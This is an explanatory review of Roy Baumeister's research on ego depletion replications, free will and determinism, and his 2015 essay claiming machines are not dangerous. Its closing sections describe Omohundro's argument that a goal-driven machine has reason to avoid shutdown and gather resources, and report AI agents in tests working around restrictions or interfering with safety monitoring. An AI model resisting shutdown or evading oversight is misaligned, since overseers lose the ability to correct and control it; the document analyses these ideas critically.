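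The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. Twenty used the pencil-and-paper "e" task, including its habit step, followed by tracing puzzles like those in the radish experiment. The other 16 had people write a story, with the depletion group avoiding the letters "a" and "n", and then make estimates that take some thought, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The preregistered analysis gave a d of 0.06, which was not significant. The results were about four times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had an effect of around 0.3. The exclusion rules had removed 30% of participants, far more than expected, so the researchers also analysed the full sample and found a significant d of 0.08.

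The tracing puzzles allow a rough comparison between the 1998 and 2021 studies. In 1998 the radish group gave up more than ten minutes before the chocolate group. In 2021 the depleted group gave up about 27 seconds before the others, after more than 16 minutes of trying. A 20-minute limit may have hidden some of the difference in 2021, but it can't account for much of the gap between the two results.

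An overly easy first task is also an unlikely explanation for these results. People who wrote without "a" and "n" found the writing far more effortful than the control group did (d = 3.09), but they were no worse at the estimates (d = 0.01). Baumeister could reply that effort is not the same as fatigue. Across the whole study, the depleted groups felt only slightly more tired than the others, and exploratory analyses suggested a larger effect among those who felt most tired. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the study could not settle the question.

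The results did not support the rival theories either. Depleted participants did not report less motivation, and people who thought willpower was limited were not more affected. But the depletion effect was so small that this was a poor test of why it happens.

### Forty minutes of hard work

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result with a much longer first task. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, they had people do a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a Go/No-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but must hold back on some. They tested 2,078 people in 14 samples around the world, some in laboratories and some online, and found an effect size (d) of 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

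To see what these figures mean, imagine 100 rested people lined up from the worst performer to the best. With no effect, the average depleted person would stand in the middle, at about the 50th percentile. With a d of 0.06 they would be at the 48th percentile, which nobody would notice in daily life. With a d of 0.31 they would be at the 38th. The 2010 estimate of 0.62 would have put them at the 27th. (These conversions assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

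| Multi-lab test | Labs | People | d | Percentile of the average depleted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 48th |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 46th |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021, as preregistered | 36 | 3,531 before exclusions | 0.06 | 48th |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 38th to 36th |

### Is it the best replicated finding in social psychology?

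Baumeister thinks ego depletion may well be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He and Tice argued this in a 2022 article, and he repeated it after the 2025 result. In his essay he gives four reasons: hundreds of published studies support depletion, some preregistered studies do too, the effect appears outside the laboratory, and the multi-lab tests include two complete successes and two partial ones. He invites readers to name a finding with a better record, and says he has received one suggestion in several years.

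The hundreds of published studies are weaker evidence than they look. On the blog Replication Index, a critic notes that social psychologists have commonly published only significant results. Baumeister says reviewers now have the opposite bias and reject positive findings because they believe the effect isn't real. He may be right, but he gives no figures.

Baumeister's count of the multi-lab tests is generous. The two complete successes must be the ones Dang led. Baumeister says that one of them "worked beautifully" and that people then ignored it, but its effect was 0.10, and one research database lists 110 citations for it. Hagger's test counts as a partial success only if one accepts the reanalysis. Baumeister says the editor told Vohs and her colleagues to bury their test's positive result in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but they report the result in the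 abstract and discuss it in the article. They had also committed in advance to the analysis that found nothing, so they were right to give it priority. Baumeister calls the 2025 effect medium or large, but by the usual convention it lies between small and medium.

He also argues that very few replications have really failed, because researchers who don't find the effect have usually not depleted anyone. This defence requires an independent way to tell when people are depleted, and in 2016 he and Vohs said the closest thing to a reliable measure was how tired people feel. By that measure, the 2021 test did deplete people slightly, but the preregistered analysis still found no effect.

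Baumeister's explanation of why multi-lab tests fail also does not fit the results. In 2023 he, Tice and Bushman reviewed such tests across social psychology and found that most had failed. The few successes mostly involved live contact between people, and he blames computerised procedures for many of the failures. But Vohs's laboratories used paper tasks with an experimenter present and found almost no effect, while the strongest result for depletion came from computer tasks, partly online. The length of the first task explains this pattern better. Baumeister also points to task length, and says the organisers in 2016 wanted something fast. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), he and his co-authors welcomed the move to longer, stronger tasks, although they already described the effect as well established.

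His evidence from outside the laboratory also concerns long periods of effort. Health workers wash their hands less often as a shift goes on, and doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. Some newer research measures depletion instead of creating it. He, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Ego depletion, compensatory health beliefs, and healthy food choice*, measured it in 394 Chinese students and found that the more depleted ones were less likely to choose healthy food. This is an association, so it does not establish whether earlier self-control was the cause.

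Inzlicht accepts the 2025 result, and calls it about as convincing as psychology gets, but he thinks Baumeister has drawn the wrong lesson from it. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, argues that Dang's team produced ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. Depletion was supposed to be something different, a special resource that a few minutes of resisting biscuits could drain. He also says that the leading theories of fatigue are about motivation: tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. (He discloses that he has worked with Dang. His own summary is a little one-sided, as he describes the two large failures but not the small positive result of 2021.)

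The disagreement is partly about what to call the effect. Baumeister always thought of depletion as a kind of tiredness, and his conservation theory allows that depleted people could do more if they had to. If he and Inzlicht both expect long effort to make people worse at self-control, they differ mainly over whether the cause is a limited energy, which the 2025 experiment was not designed to test. But Inzlicht's objection to the older research applies whatever the effect is called. Many of the more than 1,000 studies of depletion used a few minutes of self-control to explain impulse buying, prejudice or poor decisions. A result from 40 minutes of hard work does not support those claims, and he thinks researchers will have to test each of them again. He estimates that an experiment using Dang's long task would need about 320 people, nearly five times as many as took part in the radish experiment.

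## What does he mean by free will, and why did he think machines are not dangerous?

Baumeister thinks self-control is a large part of what people mean by free will. He thinks humans evolved a way of controlling their actions that lets them restrain impulses, reason about their options, plan ahead and act on their own initiative, and that they needed it to live by a culture's rules. In a 2015 essay on machines, he drew on the same theory to argue that humans became agents because they wanted things, and that computers are not dangerous because they don't want anything. His theory plausibly explains how people differ from other animals, but it leaves the main philosophical question about free will unanswered. His argument about machines is much weaker, because a machine can do harm without wanting anything.

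### Free will as a way of controlling action

*Free Will in Scientific Psychology* (2008) starts from the observation that some actions are freer than others. Baumeister thought psychologists could probably never prove whether free will exists, and should instead study what differs when people act freely. He and three colleagues had asked people to rate how free someone was in imaginary situations. People gave the highest ratings when the person had thought the decision over, resisted outside pressure, or acted against their own short-term interest. When people described free actions of their own, they wrote mainly about pursuing long-term goals. Baumeister concluded that we value free will in others because it restrains them, and in ourselves because it gets us what we want in the long run.

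He suggested that self-control evolved before rational choice. In many animal groups the dominant male beats any other that takes his food, so a hungry animal does better if it can hold back. Rational choice came with culture, which gave people far more information to reason about and many more rules to follow. Self-control lets people conform to their group's rules, and reasoning lets them work out rules of their own. He saw some irony in this, since many people think of freedom as having no rules. He admitted that his evolutionary story was speculative.

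In Baumeister's account, automatic processes run most behaviour, and free will is like a passenger who occasionally grabs the steering wheel. This was his answer to the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who found brain activity several hundred milliseconds before people noticed an urge to move a finger. Baumeister accepted that unconscious processes start our movements, but thought conscious choice mattered at an earlier stage. For example, someone might decide now to walk to the shop when the rain stops, and then not need to decide consciously on each footstep.

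In his 2008 theory, Baumeister said people use free will sparingly because self-control and choice both draw on the same limited energy, which he then thought was glucose. He also treated this shared energy as evidence that the two share a mechanism. He has since dropped the idea that the brain runs out of fuel, and large replications have found little or no ego depletion after short tasks. People clearly can both restrain themselves and reason, but the evidence that both use the same supply of energy is now weak.

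In *The Science of Free Will*, Baumeister (2024) still counted limited willpower among the key features of the system. The others include imagining several possible futures, making plans, thinking logically and managing one's reputation. Reputation is unusual in a theory of free will, but an animal has more reason to think before it acts if others will remember it cheating. Including reputation also fits his long-held view that people's inner lives serve their relationships.

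### His quarrel with determinism

Baumeister thinks psychologists should have nothing to do with determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In *Why psychological scientists should disdain determinism* (2024), he and Stephan Lau, a psychologist in Berlin, argued that determinism would be useless to psychology even if it were true, because psychologists have to explain how people deal with situations that could turn out in several ways.

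Lau and Baumeister (2025), in *Free psychology?*, went on to argue that psychologists could never find strictly deterministic laws. They imagined a man called John, whose father phones and forbids him to marry his girlfriend. According to a well-established theory, people want an option more when someone tries to take it away, so John should become keener to marry her. But this holds only if he already felt free to marry her, cared about doing so, and does not believe his father knows best. The phone also has to work. They argued that the list of such conditions never ends, so the explanation is always incomplete.

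Psychologists also can't say exactly how much keener John will be, only that people in his position tend to become keener. A coin toss becomes predictable with enough mechanical control, but nobody can isolate John from every other influence or return him to the same starting state for a second try. To predict with certainty what he will do in five years, psychologists would need to know the state of the whole world.

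These arguments are mostly sound but modest. Lau and Baumeister say clearly that determinism might still be true. But they go too far in arguing that statistics are incompatible with determinism because using statistics means assuming that several outcomes are possible. A determinist can use probabilities to describe what people don't know. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did so, and the all-knowing demon that Lau and Baumeister use to illustrate determinism comes from his essay on probability.

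Many philosophers would object that Baumeister's theory doesn't address the central dispute, which is whether free will is compatible with determinism. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, free will would require control over events before one's own birth, or over the laws of nature. Nobody has that kind of control, however good their self-control is. Compatibilists reply that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take away freedom, but that an action can be free even if it has causes.

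Baumeister's theory fits compatibilism very well, which makes his hostility to determinism puzzling. If free will consists of self-control and reasoning, people could have it in a deterministic world. If determinism does rule out free will, then free will must involve something more, which his theory doesn't describe. He has said that he became more sympathetic to compatibilism after philosophers pointed out this tension, but he still opposes determinism in his recent papers.

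### Does doubting free will make people behave worse?

Believing in free will might affect how people behave, even if nobody can prove that it exists. Vohs and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler published two experiments on this in 2008. In one, some participants read a passage in which the biologist Francis Crick dismissed free will, while others read a passage from the same book on another subject. They then solved arithmetic problems on a computer that would show the answers unless they stopped it. In the other experiment, people read statements for or against free will and later paid themselves for each question they got right. In both, those who read the case against free will cheated more. Vohs and Schooler warned that denying free will might "provide the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

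Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Nathan DeWall extended this to helping and aggression in 2009. People who had read statements against free will said they were less willing to help others in imagined situations. In another experiment, people who had read such statements served more hot sauce to someone who disliked spicy food. Baumeister thought this was because self-control takes effort, and people who hear that they have no free will may take it as permission not to make that effort.

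Others questioned whether these experiments were about free will. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in *Determinism, Self-Efficacy, and the Phenomenology of Free Will* that people easily confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that their efforts will make no difference. Determinism does not imply this, since a person's efforts may be among the causes of what happens. In *‘Irresponsible and a Disservice’*, James Miles accused Vohs, Schooler and Baumeister of studying the effects of fatalism by mistake, and quoted their own explanations as evidence.

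A more basic problem was that other researchers could not reproduce the results. In Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), a biologist complained that people often cited the cheating study as evidence that denying free will harms society, and reported that an attempt to replicate it had failed. Several more replications then failed. Participants may have found Crick's prose too difficult, so a later team tested 621 people, some with an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire, but these changes made no difference.

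Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022). They found that reading or watching arguments against free will weakens people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had seen such arguments at about the 39th percentile of those who had not. The arguments also made people slightly more fatalistic, which partly supports Holton and Miles, but they increased belief in scientific determinism about three times as much.

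The effects on behaviour were far less certain. The table gives them as g, a measure almost identical to d. A positive figure means that people who had seen arguments against free will showed more of the behaviour.

| Outcome | Experiments | All studies (95% confidence interval) | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.55) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.91) | 0.69 | 0.23 |
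| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 (−0.16 to 0.68) | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 (−0.36 to 0.07) | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Only the figure for antisocial behaviour is statistically significant, and it comes mostly from small studies, while larger ones tended to find no effect. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this pattern, all four estimates fell to zero, though they warned that the corrections for the last three rest on very few experiments. Cheating rose a great deal in the experiments that had clearly changed people's beliefs (g = 0.94) and hardly at all in the others (0.02), but three of the four results in the first group came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper.

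A few minutes of reading changes belief in free will only a little, and the change seems to fade before the session is over. In *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026), the apparent longer-term effect disappeared once the researchers made sure participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the text they had read. So we can learn little from these experiments about someone who has been convinced for years that free will is an illusion, and they do not show that the belief has no influence on behaviour.

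Surveys can include such people, but they can't show what causes what. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, part of a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 2009 work. In that 2023 study, Genschow again found that people who believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help, but belief in dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the body, was a better predictor of helping. The texts that researchers use to weaken belief in free will weaken belief in dualism by about as much, so the original experiments could not have separated the effects of the two beliefs.

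Doubting free will might also do some good. In an article republished by Rationale (2026), researchers describe two experiments in which people who read arguments against free will became more forgiving but still held wrongdoers accountable. The pooled result for punishment is in the same direction, but too uncertain to offer much support.

### Machines that want nothing

In January 2015 the website Edge published answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" It received nearly 200, according to *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015). One was Baumeister's short essay *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), which applied his theory of agency to computers.

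Baumeister argued from evolution that living things care about what happens to them because they have to survive and reproduce. They first wanted things that keep life going, such as food and sex. The agent, the part of us that chooses what to do, exists to obtain those things, and thinking helps it choose well. Humans design computers, which have never had to compete for survival. Computers may process information faster than a brain, but they have no wants for their thinking to serve. He concluded that a computer has no "I" and no capacity for malice, so computers are not dangerous "in the way snakes and hired killers are dangerous".

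Baumeister thought a machine could become a threat only if it turned into an independent agent, like a tool that rebels against its user. It would have to make choices that went against its programmer's wishes, which would take something like free will. At the very least, it would have to reprogram itself in flexible ways that nobody had programmed in advance, and Baumeister could not see how a thing without wants would get this ability. He added that a computer with an urge to survive would probably direct its anger at the computer industry, because newer models make old ones obsolete.

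He is probably right that malice is the wrong thing to worry about. The film computer that turns on humanity out of hatred is a mechanical version of the myth of pure evil, which he had rejected in *Evil*. But he rejected the myth to look for the real causes of harm, and he traced much of that harm to gain and ideals. A robber may have nothing against the shopkeeper. A hired killer may feel nothing about his victim, and is dangerous because he does what someone pays him to do. So one of Baumeister's own examples suggests that a lack of malice does not make a machine safe. Obedience does not make it safe either, since a machine that obeys one person can threaten everyone else.

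Baumeister could reply that greed and idealism are also motives, and that computers don't have those either. This reply works only if a machine has to want something, as animals do, before it can pursue a goal.

Baumeister assumed that goals grow out of a drive to survive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that having a goal can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Suppose a machine can make plans, and its goal is to keep a warehouse stocked. It can't order anything after someone switches it off, so the plans in which it keeps running will usually achieve the goal better than those in which it stops. It has a similar reason to acquire money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed the argument.

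Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that compare plans by how well they achieve some goal over time, which excludes a program that only sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal. He also expected these tendencies only where designers had done nothing to counteract them, and designers might build a planner that stops whenever someone asks it to. But the argument shows that lacking an evolved drive is not enough to make a machine harmless.

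Baumeister's claim that a machine would need something like free will to go against its programmer's wishes is also doubtful. Ordinary software does this whenever it has a bug, because it follows what the programmer wrote, not what they meant. The problem is greater with modern AI systems, because developers don't write out most of the systems' behaviour as instructions. They adjust a huge number of numerical settings until a system's outputs score well. The system may then learn something other than what they wanted, without choosing to rebel.

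This part of the essay also fits poorly with his own theory of free will. He says free will lets people resist impulses and follow rules. A machine that pursued its goal without that ability would be like a person with a strong motive and no restraint, which is roughly how he explains violence. On his theory, a machine with free will might be safer than one without it, although anyone who can reason about rules can also find reasons to break them.

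### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In tests, researchers have seen some AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, work around restrictions or interfere with safety monitoring. This is close to what Baumeister said would make a machine a threat, which was acting on its own against its user's wishes. He was thinking of desktop and laptop computers, which could not do this in 2015.

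Such behaviour does not show whether these systems want anything. A system may keep going when it ought to stop because developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because it has aims of its own. To tell the two apart, researchers could test whether it pursues the same goal across unrelated tasks, even when this makes it worse at the task its user has set.

People's intuitions don't help much here. In *The Robot With A Hidden Agenda*, another of the Edge essays, Knutson (2015) distinguished automata, whose creators are blamed when something goes wrong, from agents, which act on their own agendas and are blamed themselves. He pointed out that people make this distinction quickly and naturally, even though agency is hard to define. They may therefore see an agenda in a system that is only repeating what its training rewarded. Baumeister could accept that systems sometimes behave like this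 and still maintain that computers want nothing, but he would then need another reason to think them safe.
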